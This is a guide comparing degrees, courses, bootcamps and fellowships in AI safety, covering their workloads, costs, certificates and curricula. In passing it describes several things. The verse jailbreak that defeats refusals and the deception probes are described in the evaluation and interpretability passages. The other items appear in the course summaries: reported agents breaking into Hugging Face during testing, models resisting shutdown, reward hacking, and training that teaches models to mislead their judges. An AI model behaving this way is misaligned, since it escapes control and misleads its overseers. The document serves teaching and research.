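Cambridge also offers a research-only PhD in Global Risk and Resilience, which takes three to four years full time or up to seven part time. Each student has a principal supervisor and at least one academic adviser. Students attend CSER's weekly seminar, present their work at a CSER event every year, and may sit in on MPhil modules if their supervisor and the teachers agree.

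Every student starts on probation. In her third term she submits a thesis plan, an account of her first year and a 10,000-word piece of written work, and two assessors question her about them. She can continue only if she passes. At the end she submits a thesis of up to 80,000 words and defends it in an oral examination before two examiners.

Applying is quite different from applying to the MPhil. The University of Cambridge requires candidates to find a willing supervisor and discuss the project before they apply. The proposal can be two pages long and must identify a gap in existing work and set concrete goals for the first year. A strong candidate whose topic interests none of the available supervisors won't get in. Candidates should therefore write to supervisors well before the deadline and expect some to have no room.

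The PhD has three starting dates. The application deadline is 8 December 2026 for October 2027, 30 September 2027 for January 2028, and 13 January 2028 for April 2028. The course funding deadline is 8 December 2026 for all three, so a candidate who applies after that will probably need funding from another source.

To continue to a doctorate, Cambridge master's students normally need a pass in an MPhil by research or a distinction in an MPhil by advanced study (the taught version). The global risk MPhil is taught, so its students should expect to need a distinction. A student who starts it in October 2027 and moves straight to a doctorate will finish in 2031 or 2032.

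The University of Cambridge tells applicants that its doctoral graduates "will be uniquely qualified in the sector" and in a strong position for careers in governments, international organisations, charities, consultancies and universities. It gives no employment figures to support this. The claim is plausible for jobs at a think tank that wants someone who has spent four years on, say, the governance of dangerous biology. It is less plausible for ordinary university jobs, because philosophy and politics departments mostly hire people trained in their own discipline, and an interdisciplinary candidate may have to persuade each department that she belongs there.

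### Florida's master's in AI safety

Florida's degree would be closer to AI safety than anything at Cambridge, but nobody can enrol in it yet. The University of Florida's *Education* describes a two-year master's made up of three graduate certificates, each with three courses, followed by a capstone project with an industry partner. The certificates are "stackable", which normally means that a student can take one by itself and count it towards the full degree later. Someone with a job could stop after the first three courses and still have a certificate.

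The certificate in socio-technical systems covers the ethics of new technologies and their place in society. The Safe AI certificate covers topics from risk assessment to systems that engineers can prove to be safe, and the philosophy behind them. The AI governance certificate covers decisions within organisations, within countries and between countries. Alignment would mostly fall under Safe AI, so perhaps a third of the courses would deal with it. A student would need to check the individual syllabuses to see how much technical work those courses involve.

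The University of Florida's *Research and Resources* (2026) described the university as "developing" the degree in April, and the university still used that word in August. It had not announced approval, an opening date, fees or entry requirements. Unless that changes, applicants for 2027 will need to consider other programmes. The university already has a master's in AI systems, which is easy to confuse with the planned degree. Like the planned degree, it has nine courses and a capstone, for 30 credit hours, but its subjects are computer science, mathematics, engineering and ethics, according to the university's *Master's Programs*.

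Members of the Renwick Program in AI Ethics are developing the safety degree. Their college already runs a graduate course on AI ethics for technology leaders. Of the seven guest speakers whose lectures the college has put online, three work at Google, including a research engineer on Google DeepMind's media integrity team, and another is a diplomat from the European Union's office in San Francisco. None of the seven comes from an organisation that works mainly on alignment. The safety degree may well have other teachers, but judging by the existing course, it could lean towards the responsible use of AI in companies.

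### Valencia's diploma in testing AI

The International Programme on AI Evaluation teaches people to test AI systems. Its organisers planned online teaching from February to April 2026 and an in-person week in Valencia in May. According to UPV, the city's technical university, the programme's driving force is José Hernández-Orallo, a professor there who also directs research at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. ValgrAI, a graduate school and research network for AI in the Valencia region, awards the diploma, which carries 15 ECTS credits, a quarter of a full academic year.

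The organisers offered 40 places and paid for tuition, travel and accommodation during the week in Spain. Participants paid only for insurance and any visa. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the work on AI safety. The deadline for the 2026 edition was 8 December 2025.

*Evaluation* covers several activities that people often confuse. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a score at the end, and it can miss faults that red teaming finds. For example, a model might refuse 99 out of 100 dangerous requests in a benchmark, but answer nearly all of them when a red team puts them in verse. The benchmark result would be correct, but only for the wording the testers used. An official deciding whether the model was safe to release would need both results, and someone who could explain why they differ.

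*International Programme on AI Evaluations*, the organisers' announcement, lists ten modules. Most are about measurement: metrics and experimental method, benchmarks and leaderboards, red teaming, and construct-based evaluation, which means identifying the underlying ability a test measures. The others include mechanistic interpretability, governance, and alignment and control evaluations. Each module has a small practical project, and the programme ends with an original study carried out in teams with a mentor.

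The programme's 15 ECTS credits stand for 375 to 450 hours of work, but only 150 hours are scheduled: 90 online, 20 in practical courses and 40 in Valencia. The rest is private study. The organisers told applicants to expect about 20 hours of work a week, which comes to roughly 300 hours over three months and the final week, somewhat short of the 375-hour minimum. Even so, the workload would have been hard to combine with a full-time job.

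The announcement acknowledges that people can do great work without an academic background, but argues that academic credentials may give decision-makers a signal they can rely on. Because the programme is so small and well funded, much of that signal would come from the selection of its 40 participants. The teaching would have to add to it, most likely through the team study, because an employer can read the result.

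In Spain, universities design their own expert diplomas, which rank below an official master's. A participant who wants to count the 15 credits towards a degree at another university should therefore get that university's agreement first.

The organisers called the 2026 edition a pilot and hoped to turn it into a full master's in the next academic year. They also invited readers on their website to "join the next cohort", but the dates beside the invitation were for 2026. A second edition and a master's are best treated as plans until the organisers publish dates for them.

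### How degrees in AI ethics and AI policy differ

Many more universities teach AI ethics or AI policy than AI safety, and their degrees can have similar-sounding titles, but the curricula differ. In October 2021, Cambridge started a two-year, part-time master's in the responsible use of AI for people with jobs, taught through online classes and week-long residential sessions. According to Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*, the subjects were philosophy, machine learning, policy, race theory, design, computer science, engineering and law.

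Stephen Cave, who ran the centre behind that degree, said at the launch that many risks from AI were "much more immediate than a robot revolt", referring to bias and injustice. One example is a program for ranking job applicants that marked women down. An alignment researcher would be interested in how the program went wrong. Its makers wanted to find good employees, but they trained it on past hiring decisions, and it learned to copy those decisions. She would want a training method that avoids this kind of mistake in general, including in far more capable systems. An ethics student would spend more time on who was harmed, who was responsible and what the company should have done.

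Lee and Singleton, in *Imperial launches UK’s first master’s degree*, describe Imperial College London's new MSc in AI, Economics and Policy, a joint course from its business school and computing department. Students learn how AI systems work, then study competition, digital markets, the economics of AI, and regulation, with the option of a research project or an internship. Imperial aims to prepare them for careers in regulators, government, compliance and consulting. Applications were due to open in August 2026 for a first class in September 2027.

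| Programme | Main subject | Where alignment comes in | First students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience | Catastrophic and existential risks of every kind | Within AI, one of several risks | October 2025 |
| Florida MS in AI Safety | Technology and society, safe AI, governance | Mainly in one certificate of three | None yet |
| Valencia diploma in AI evaluation | Testing AI systems | One module of ten, with another on interpretability | Planned for February 2026 |
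| Cambridge part-time master's in responsible AI | The ethics of AI and its effects on society | No separate place in the launch outline | October 2021 |
| Imperial MSc in AI, Economics and Policy | Markets, competition and regulation | No separate place in the launch outline | September 2027 |

The universities describe each of these programmes, except the Cambridge MPhil, as the first of its kind in Britain or in the world. These claims don't contradict each other, because each university defines its category narrowly enough to be the only one in it, but they don't help applicants.

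She would do better to start with the task she wants to do. If she wants to draft the rule that makes AI developers report serious incidents, Imperial's course looks more useful than most degrees with "safety" in the title, because the work requires knowing what powers a regulator has and how companies will try to avoid them. The Cambridge MPhil would give her a better idea of which incidents might lead to a catastrophe. Neither would teach her to find out why a model gives deceptive answers. Of the five, Valencia comes closest to teaching that, with a few weeks of practical work, but people who do this for a living have usually spent much longer learning how.

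### An ordinary PhD with the right supervisor

A doctorate in alignment is usually a doctorate in computer science. The word "alignment" does not appear on the certificate, and the student specialises in it through the choice of supervisor and thesis. A student who spends five years studying how models represent falsehoods can take the same examinations and receive the same degree as someone in the same department who spends those years making databases faster. Applicants should therefore choose a supervisor before they choose a university.

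Applicants can start with university teachers who run alignment courses, though running a course shows only that a teacher is interested in the subject. The work their doctoral students have published in the last two years is better evidence. Applicants should also ask those students how often they meet their supervisor, how much computing power they can use, and whether the supervisor is about to leave for a company. If the supervisor leaves, a student may end up with a new one who knows little about her topic.

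American departments usually admit PhD students straight from a bachelor's degree, teach them for a year or two, and expect the whole doctorate to take five or six years. They normally cover tuition and pay a stipend in return for teaching or research. A British PhD takes three or four years, often after a master's, and a place doesn't guarantee funding.

Britain also has centres for doctoral training, which admit a group of funded students each year and teach them together alongside their research. Two have safe AI in their names. The University of York's centre focuses on assuring the safety of autonomous systems throughout their working lives, and draws on law, philosophy and the social sciences as well as computing. A typical problem is how the makers of a driverless vehicle or a medical device could justify claiming that it is safe enough to use. King's College London and Imperial set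 up theirs to work on safe and trusted AI, especially systems that reason with explicit models and rules, whose behaviour is easier to check than a neural network's. Its public funding began in 2019 and covered a limited number of intakes, so applicants for 2027 may want to ask whether it has any places left.

Both centres do serious work on safety, and some of their students have probably ended up working on topics close to alignment. But a student who wants to study deception in large language models could spend four years at either without meeting a supervisor who works on it. She should check the list of supervisors even if a centre has "safe" in its name.

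Some scholarships are specifically for research on existential risk. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, offers PhD fellowships in AI existential safety named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In past rounds they have covered tuition and fees and paid students in the United States, Britain and Canada $40,000 a year to live on, with $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing. Fellows still need to be admitted to a university. The main advantage of such a scholarship is that a student can work on a question that her supervisor finds interesting but has no grant for.

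### Is a PhD worth the years?

The case for a PhD is that it teaches things shorter programmes can't. Students on the Harvard alignment course had about a month for their final projects. That is enough time to repeat a known experiment with a change, but not to discover after half a year that a question is bad and learn to pick a better one. The Cambridge programme's intended outcomes include the ability to redesign a project around unforeseen problems, which students can learn only by having a project go wrong while there is still time to save it.

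A doctoral student also has a supervisor who reads her work for years, and she has to pass an oral examination in person. If she has funding, she pays less in fees than she would for a master's. Most university posts and some research jobs in industry require a doctorate.

The case against a doctorate is mostly about time. Someone who starts in October 2027 will finish in 2030 or 2031 in Britain, and in 2032 or 2033 in the United States. AI will have changed a great deal by then, so the thesis topic may be obsolete, and advice that a government needed in 2028 may be useless in 2032. If the important decisions about AI come within a few years, a student who is still training will miss them. University groups also have less computing power than companies, and often no access to the inner workings of the latest models.

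A small calculation helps to show where the two sides part. Suppose that a woman could start as a junior researcher now and do one unit of useful work a year. A PhD takes d years, during which she does a fraction p of that. Afterwards she does 1 + g units a year, because the training has made her better. Her work remains useful for T years from today. Without the PhD she produces T units in all; with it she produces pd + (1 + g)(T − d). The PhD comes out ahead when

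T > d × (1 + (1 − p)/g).

| Length of PhD (d) | Useful work during it (p) | Gain afterwards (g) | PhD pays if her work stays useful for more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 years |
| 4 years | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5.6 years |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 0.25 | 12 years |
| 6 years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 years |

Nobody has measured p or g, so the numbers in the table are only examples, but they show that the choice of supervisor can matter as much as any forecast about the pace of AI. A student whose thesis is useful alignment research gives up little by doing a doctorate, and its benefits can outweigh that loss within six years. If she instead spends the first half of the doctorate on compulsory courses and her supervisor's older projects, making up the loss takes much longer.

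The calculation assumes that she could get a research job now, which is its weakest assumption for most applicants. If she instead has only a 50% chance of getting one, would do nothing useful for the field without one, and is certain to get one after a PhD, then on the figures in the first row the PhD is ahead as soon as she finishes it. People who tell students to skip the PhD tend to have in mind someone who already has a job offer, while people who recommend it are often thinking of someone who doesn't.

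The usefulness of a degree also depends on the kind of work. Theoretical researchers need years of mathematics, and a university is one of the few places that will pay them to learn it. Empirical researchers can learn much of their craft anywhere by running experiments under a good mentor. In governance, a doctorate in law or economics brings authority with officials, but legislators may draft and vote on a new law in less time than it takes to write a thesis about it.

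An applicant can delay choosing between a PhD and a job by applying for both in the same winter and comparing any offers in the spring. She can also leave a PhD before finishing it. Many American departments award a master's degree to students who leave partway, and at Cambridge the third-term review gives the student and her supervisor an early chance to stop.

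## Certificate courses outside the universities

Someone unsure about a career in AI safety can try the subject free for a week before considering a degree. BlueDot Impact teaches four online courses, and application deadlines for the next rounds fall between 15 and 29 November 2026. It also runs the Project Sprint, in which participants do a small technical project.

In the taught courses, participants read and write on their own for a few hours, then join a small group, usually about eight people, for a two-hour video call with a facilitator. They can cover a unit a week alongside a job, or a unit a day in one intensive week. BlueDot describes its facilitators as experts, and those on the governance course work in AI governance. All five courses are free.

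| Course | Units | Total time | Preparation for each unit | Background expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 5 | 25 hours | 3 hours | None |
| Technical AI Safety | 6 | 30 hours | 2–3 hours | The basics of how developers train language models |
| Frontier AI Governance | 6 | 40 hours | 4–5 hours | Some familiarity with AI's abilities and risks |
| Biosecurity | 6 | 30 hours | 2–3 hours | None |
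| Project Sprint | None | 25 hours | Project work, with a one-hour group check-in each week | Coding, and the technical course or equivalent knowledge |

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course is for people from any profession who are new to the field. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. The course starts with the race to build AGI and the causes of AI progress. The third unit covers three dangers (loss of control, authoritarian rule and biological weapons), and the fourth compares strategies, including slowing development down. In the last unit, participants plan what they will do themselves. By September 2026, the first unit also covered an incident that July in which, according to METR, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

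BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* course now takes about 40 hours, up from 25, and its examples come mainly from the United States. In the outline from May 2026, before the course grew, participants started by checking companies' claims about their models against outside measurements. Later they compared proposals for governing AI and argued against their own positions. One unit dealt with disputed questions, such as who, if anyone, should slow the development of the most advanced models, and whether companies should let anyone download them.

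BlueDot Impact's *Biosecurity* is the only one of the five that isn't mainly about AI. Its units follow the course of an outbreak, from preventing an engineered pandemic and detecting the first infections to blocking transmission and developing treatments. According to BlueDot Impact's outline, participants in several units choose one topic to study for an hour. One option is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen.

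Donors pay for these courses. In early 2025 BlueDot Impact put the cost of a shorter governance course at roughly £600 per participant. It also offers grants of up to $20,000 for projects and of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field.

### The technical course, unit by unit

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course requires only a basic understanding of how developers train language models, and BlueDot offers a two-hour course for people who lack it. The coursework consists of reading, writing and discussion. Programming comes later, in the Project Sprint.

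Unit 1 is about aims. Participants discuss what success with advanced AI would look like and why it is hard to build AI safely.

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* covers training, starting with the choice of data and moving on to reinforcement learning from human feedback. One reading describes how a programming mistake at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward, so an answer that should have earned +3 earned −3. Because the training method itself still worked, the model learned to write the kind of text that human raters had liked least, which was obscene.

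The unit's last part covers scalable oversight, which gets a week of its own in the Fields Institute course. BlueDot Impact's required reading takes 25 minutes, and it lists eight optional items. These include papers on debate and on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Participants who skip these papers will know what the methods are for, but probably not whether the experiments support them.

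BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* covers evaluations of what a model can do and what it tends to do. The two can differ, as when a model can write a computer virus but refuses every request for one. One reading is about whether models that resisted shutdown in an experiment were protecting themselves or had received ambiguous instructions. A tester could investigate by repeating the experiment with an instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task. If the resistance disappears, ambiguity is the better explanation.

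Participants also choose one of four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta) and spend an hour studying how it tests for safety. For Anthropic, BlueDot Impact assigns the company's safety policy and its reports on two models from 2026. These are a company's accounts of its own work, so the group discussion will probably go better if members have chosen different companies.

The outline in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* lists interpretability as Unit 4, with 35 minutes on how AI "thinks" and two hours on the methods in practice. A participant's notes, also called *Technical AI Safety* (2025), mention a study of probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity, in this case to recognise deception. The probability that a probe rated a random deceptive answer as more suspicious than a random honest one was between 0.96 and 0.999,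 where guessing would give 0.5.

A probe that sounds nearly perfect can still raise many false alarms if deception is rare. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive answer it catches. Someone who has only heard of probes may not think of this problem, which becomes obvious soon after trying to use one.

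BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* assumes that some dangerous systems will get past the earlier safeguards. Its readings cover coups, pandemics, infrastructure collapse, and gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions to AI until they have lost control. Participants then try to "break the kill chain", the series of steps that leads to the harm. If an attacker needs four steps and has an even chance at each, the attack succeeds once in 16 attempts. A defence that lowers one of those chances to one in ten reduces the success rate to once in 80. The method suits a pandemic better than gradual disempowerment, which has no attacker and may have no single step that anyone would want to stop. The participant who wrote the 2025 notes nevertheless chose disempowerment for this exercise.

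BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* gives careers advice. Participants spend nearly two hours choosing a focus and an hour writing a one-page plan. The readings include an article on the skills technical safety teams need and a guide for software engineers who want to make a first contribution within a week.

The outline gives no times for Unit 1, but each of the other units needs about two and a half to three and a half hours of preparation. With six two-hour discussions, the total is about the 30 hours that BlueDot advertises. Unit 6 takes five of those hours, which leaves about 25 for AI safety itself.

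People who want to build something can continue with BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. Participants spend 25 hours extending a paper or improving research software, get expert advice at a weekly check-in, and publish a blog post about the result. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR and fixed bugs in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research. Although 25 hours is little time for research, it is enough to fix a bug carefully and produce code that an employer can review line by line.

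### What earns a BlueDot certificate

Everyone who completes BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course gets a digital certificate to show to employers or post on LinkedIn. The course description doesn't define "complete", and BlueDot keeps its attendance requirements in a separate policy. The clearest rule is from BlueDot's older *AI Governance Fast-Track*, which held its last round in February 2025. Participants earned that certificate by attending all five discussions and completing the required independent learning.

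Participants could miss a session and still earn the certificate. BlueDot Impact's *Policies*, also from the older courses, told those who couldn't make their usual time to join another group that week. Participants who broke the attendance rules could get a written warning and, very rarely, lose their place. Neither set of rules mentions a test or a mark. The current conditions are probably similar, but anyone who needs the certificate may want to check the current policy before missing a session.

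BlueDot also gives a certificate for The Future of AI, an introductory course of about two hours that people take on their own. They earn it by completing all the exercises, according to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*. A BlueDot certificate can therefore represent two hours of work or forty, so employers should check which course it is for.

Forgery is a smaller worry because BlueDot gives each certificate its own public web page. *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* (Baldwin, 2026) displays a certificate with an issue date and an identification number. An employer can check in a minute that a certificate is genuine, but can't learn from that check how well Baldwin argued on the calls.

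*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) covers an earlier BlueDot course that included a project. Of the participants, 67% attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project. BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects as high quality, so about 28% of participants produced one rated high quality.

Suppose that half the participants were strong candidates and half were weak. The actual attendance figure would fit if 74% of the strong and 60% of the weak came to session 8, and the actual project figure would fit if 46% of the strong and 10% of the weak did good projects. These splits between strong and weak are invented. An employer who knows that someone attended should then put the chance that she is strong at 74/(74 + 60), or 55%, hardly better than the 50% he started with. If he knows instead that she did a good project, the chance is 46/(46 + 10), or 82%.

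The real gap could be larger or smaller, because BlueDot graded the projects itself and AI tools can now do far more of the work in such a project than they could in 2024.

### Courses from the Center for AI Safety and student groups

The Center for AI Safety, an American charity, ran a free course that took about twice as many hours as most BlueDot courses. Its *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* describes the run from July to October 2024. Participants spent nine weeks on readings and two-hour group discussions, then four weeks on a personal project. At about five hours a week, the course took roughly 65 hours. The certificate required attendance during the first nine weeks and "an output" from the project.

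Participants could spend as much time on the project as they liked, and it could be a short report or a critique of a claim about AI safety that they disagreed with. The rule includes no minimum standard, so even a hasty critique would have earned the certificate unless the organisers applied an unpublished standard. Participants did have to share the project with the rest of the course, and some people work harder when others will see the result.

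The course required no technical knowledge and drew heavily on older fields, such as safety engineering and game theory. Safety engineers commonly put several barriers between a fault and an accident. If three independent barriers each let through one fault in ten, only one fault in a thousand gets past all of them, but one in ten does if the same weakness defeats all three. Shared weaknesses are a concern when a company uses one AI model to check another, particularly if it trained both on the same data.

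The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* still describes a textbook and an online course. Applicants should confirm that a new class has a start date before planning around it.

Student groups also run introductory courses, often with other people's materials. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group that ran in spring 2026 and then online that summer. Members meet weekly in small sections led by teaching assistants, and the organisers assign no work outside the meetings. If each meeting lasted two hours, the course would take 16 hours. The organisers don't mention a certificate.

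The course begins with a self-paced introduction to machine learning. Its later topics range from forecasts of AI progress to American export controls on China. Two of them cover the two parts of the alignment problem, which are outer alignment (whether the objective that developers give a system matches what they want) and inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues that objective).

The readings for MIT AI Alignment's *Week 2*, on outer alignment, include an article by Google DeepMind with examples of reward hacking. In one well-known case, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. According to another reading, training on human approval can teach language models to mislead the people who judge them, which is the same failure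 with approval as the measure instead of height. Members should be able to explain by the end of the week why better measures of success help without solving the problem, but they are not tested on this.

Organisers changed the *AI Safety Fundamentals* curriculum between spring and summer, adding material on models that detect when they are being tested. A student-run course can change this quickly because a few people make the decisions, but it can also end when they graduate. The course may be different by the time a reader applies.

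Running such a course may teach the organisers more than the members. *I made an AI safety fellowship* describes an eight-week course that a student in Christchurch, New Zealand, built on BlueDot's materials for about nine people, most of them studying computer science. It took about 150 hours to organise and run, and the student called it the most useful thing they had done that year. Groups that do want to give certificates can use the AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook. Its *AI Safety Courses* lists common conditions for courses that use the textbook: attendance at 80% of sessions or more, reading and active discussion, and a final project or equivalent. The exact rules vary by organiser, so Atlas certificates may represent quite different amounts of work.

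### Certifications by examination

The IAPP, an association for people who work in privacy and data protection, awards the AI Governance Professional (AIGP) certification to those who pass its exam. The certification prepares people for different jobs than BlueDot's governance course does, although the two titles are easy to confuse.

OpenCourser's *AI Governance Professional AIGP Certification Masterclass*, a listing for a commercial preparation course, gives the four parts of the examination: the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, the governance of AI development, and the governance of its use. None is about alignment. A question might well touch on it, since a company that governs a model's development has to ask whether the model does what it should, but a candidate could pass without being able to explain reward hacking or scalable oversight.

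The examination suits people who want to work on AI compliance at a company, but it offers little to someone who wants to advise a ministry on catastrophic risk. At a bank that wants to use AI to decide who gets a loan, for example, a certified employee should know which laws apply, who has to approve the system and what records the bank must keep. BlueDot tells applicants that its governance course does not cover corporate compliance or companies' internal rules for using AI. Its participants are more likely to discuss whether a government should be able to stop the training of a dangerous model.

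An examination has one clear advantage over a certificate of completion, which is that people can fail it. A pass shows that the holder knew a set body of material on a particular day, but not that she can use it. Recruiters should look closely at the wording on a CV. The preparation course listed by OpenCourser comes with more than 20 hours of video, 400 practice questions and its own "automatic certificate of completion", which a person can hold without having sat the IAPP's examination.

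### How much work a certificate represents

One ECTS credit represents 25 to 30 hours of work, so the courses' workloads can be compared with that of a degree. Only the courses in the last two rows of the table lead to actual credits.

| Programme | Hours of work | In ECTS credits |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy or the Project Sprint | 25 | 0.8–1 |
| Technical AI Safety or Biosecurity | 30 | 1–1.2 |
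| Frontier AI Governance | 40 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Center for AI Safety course, 2024 | About 65 | 2.2–2.6 |
| All five BlueDot courses together | 150 | 5–6 |
| Valencia diploma in AI evaluation | 375–450 | 15 |
| Full-time academic year | 1,500–1,800 | 60 |

A BlueDot course involves roughly one to one and a half credits of work. The Valencia diploma requires at least nine times as much work as the longest BlueDot course, and more than twice as much as all five combined. A full-time year of study takes as much work as completing the technical course 50 or 60 times.

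Course hours are a crude measure of learning. An experienced programmer may learn more in 30 well-chosen hours than in a term of lectures that repeat what they already know. The certificate courses' reading lists are also often newer than a university's. But however good the teaching, nobody becomes a competent experimenter in 30 hours spent mostly on reading and discussion. An employer can reasonably expect someone with the technical certificate to know what a probe is, but will have to check whether they can build one.

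### What participants say the courses changed

A few participants have written about their experience. Their accounts are anecdotal and probably mostly positive, because people who drop out early have little reason to write about it.

*Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* is an account by a software engineer who had done some reading beforehand but had never looked seriously at evaluations or threat models. The interpretability unit changed what the engineer worked on and led to a project on circuits, the parts of a neural network that carry out particular computations. The engineer also valued the weekly calls, which helped with remembering the reading and keeping up with it during a busy few weeks. Baldwin, who already knew many of the core ideas in depth, reports a smaller change, a better view of how the areas fit together. The course is a thirty-hour overview, so it will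 do more for someone who has gaps in their knowledge.

A microbiologist in Nigeria gives a more mixed account in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*. He began with a vague idea that metagenomics, the sequencing of all the genetic material in a sample, could help countries prepare for pandemics. During the course he narrowed this to a plan for a mobile laboratory to take samples in rural areas, where there are no sewers to monitor. He also thought that people discussing AGI strategy assumed strong institutions and reliable infrastructure, which many countries lack. When he wrote, nobody in biosecurity had shown interest in his plan.

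A reader working through the public curriculum alone asked him what she would miss by not joining a group. He answered that the course brings people into a community, though he was still finding out how useful that was and felt it favoured certain kinds of people and places. He thought she would enjoy it anyway.

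## Bootcamps, summer schools and research fellowships

Technical bootcamps start with the programming that BlueDot's technical course leaves out. Summer schools rely more on talks. Research fellowships last two to five months and include hardly any coursework.

### ARENA, week by week

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, trains people for technical jobs in AI safety. Its ninth edition has about 30 places and runs from 5 October to 6 November 2026, according to ARENA's call for applicants. Participants work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that also houses BlueDot and the testing organisation Apollo Research, so they can meet people who already do such work.

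The first week is optional and covers the basics of deep learning. Participants train neural networks and study backpropagation, the calculation that shows how much each number in a network contributes to its error. In the second week they build their own version of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and learn the main techniques of interpretability.

The third week is on reinforcement learning. Participants run experiments in Gym, a set of practice environments, and study how developers train language models on human feedback or on answers that a program can check. In the fourth week, participants write a multiple-choice benchmark and run it on current models with Inspect, a software library from the British government's AI Security Institute. They also build agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps, and can study AI control, the problem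 of using a model safely even if it is working against its users. The last week is for a capstone project, such as replicating a paper.

In one exercise from the interpretability week, participants replicate a well-known paper on indirect object identification. They give GPT-2 a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which it usually continues with "Mary", and try to find which parts of the network are responsible. They subtract the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". Then they change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, and measure the difference again.

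Suppose the difference is +3 for the original sentence and −3 for the altered one. Participants now run the altered sentence again, but replace the output of one attention head with its output from the original run. (An attention head is a component that moves information between words.) If the difference rises from −3 to 0, that head has restored half of the original preference:

(patched − altered) / (original − altered) = (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5.

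Most heads restore almost nothing. Of the few that matter, some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name into the answer. Path patching, a more precise version of the method, replaces only what one head passes to another, which shows which heads depend on each other. The results need careful interpretation because GPT-2 has spare heads that take over when the usual ones fail, and a head that seems inactive may be one of these. ARENA suggests applying the method to other behaviour, or improving it, as a capstone project.

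Applicants to ARENA need to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They fill in a form that takes up to 90 minutes, then take a coding test and have an online interview. The deadline for the autumn edition was 12 July. Participants do about eight hours of preparatory exercises before the course. They spend most days at the start of the course programming in pairs, with teaching assistants on hand. ARENA doesn't pay participants, but it covers travel, visa costs, accommodation and meals.

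ARENA's materials are public, and it runs an online chat group for people who study them alone. TARA, a part-time programme in the Asia-Pacific region, spreads the ARENA curriculum over 14 weeks, with Saturday meetings in participants' home cities. It lets people study together without leaving their jobs to spend a month in London. For its second round of 2026, TARA hoped to run groups in cities including Sydney, Tokyo, Manila and Bangalore, depending on demand.

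### ML4Good and the Iliad Intensive

ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps for about 20 people each. It scheduled four in Europe for September and October 2026. Two are on its technical track, one in Britain and one in France, and two are on governance and strategy, both in France. In spring it had also advertised bootcamps in Canada and South Africa. Tuition, accommodation and meals are free. Participants pay for their own travel, with some help for those who need it. They normally live in or near the bootcamp's region.

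The technical track is for people with some technical background. The other track began in July 2025 as a ten-day governance bootcamp that required no technical knowledge. According to ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp*, the organisers adapted the format of their technical bootcamps to teach governance, communication and strategy. For both tracks, they now look for people who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, a university course or a lot of reading. Eight days is too short to learn machine learning from scratch, but someone who has read about AI safety can find out in that time whether they enjoy working on it all day.

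The Iliad Intensive is for mathematicians. Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, normally runs it for four weeks in London or Berkeley, although the August 2026 edition lasted three. According to Iliad, each day runs from 10am to 6pm and includes about 6.5 hours of learning, or about 130 hours over 20 days. The University of Hong Kong's alignment course spreads almost the same workload over a whole term.

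Each day has its own module. The April 2026 edition grouped the modules into alignment, learning theory, interpretability, agency, and safety guarantees. One day covered idealised agents, including the requirement that an agent's preferences be coherent. An agent with incoherent preferences might prefer C to A, B to C, and A to B. If it starts with A and will pay $1 for each swap it prefers, it will trade A for C, C for B, and B for A, leaving it with A again but $3 poorer. Researchers use arguments like this to reason about AI systems that don't exist yet, though they disagree about how closely real systems will resemble these ideal agents.

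Iliad expects more mathematics and less coding than ARENA does. On the reinforcement learning day in April, students could choose between a sheet of mathematical problems and ARENA's introduction to the subject. Most students have a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Someone without such a degree said they had taken courses in calculus and probability and had studied linear algebra and real analysis on their own. An organiser replied that this would probably have been enough in April, but that the standard might rise.

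Iliad offers $5,000 towards travel and housing for each Intensive, according to *Announcing*, the call for its autumn programmes. The last Intensive of the year is in London from 2 to 27 November 2026, and applications closed on 28 September. Iliad doesn't offer visas, though it has provided letters of invitation in the past, so applicants from abroad may want to look into visas early. Fields Academy now lists the Intensive's curriculum as suggested reading for its Toronto course on mathematics for AI safety.

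### Summer schools: lectures in Prague, projects in Chicago

The Human-Aligned AI Summer School teaches mainly through lectures, with smaller workshops, discussions and expert panels. It is intended for doctoral students, working researchers and talented students who already understand current machine learning. The sixth edition took place in Prague from 13 to 16 July 2026. The organisers reviewed applications as they arrived and expected to fill most places by mid-June. The 2025 school also lasted four days and had some money to help with participants' costs.

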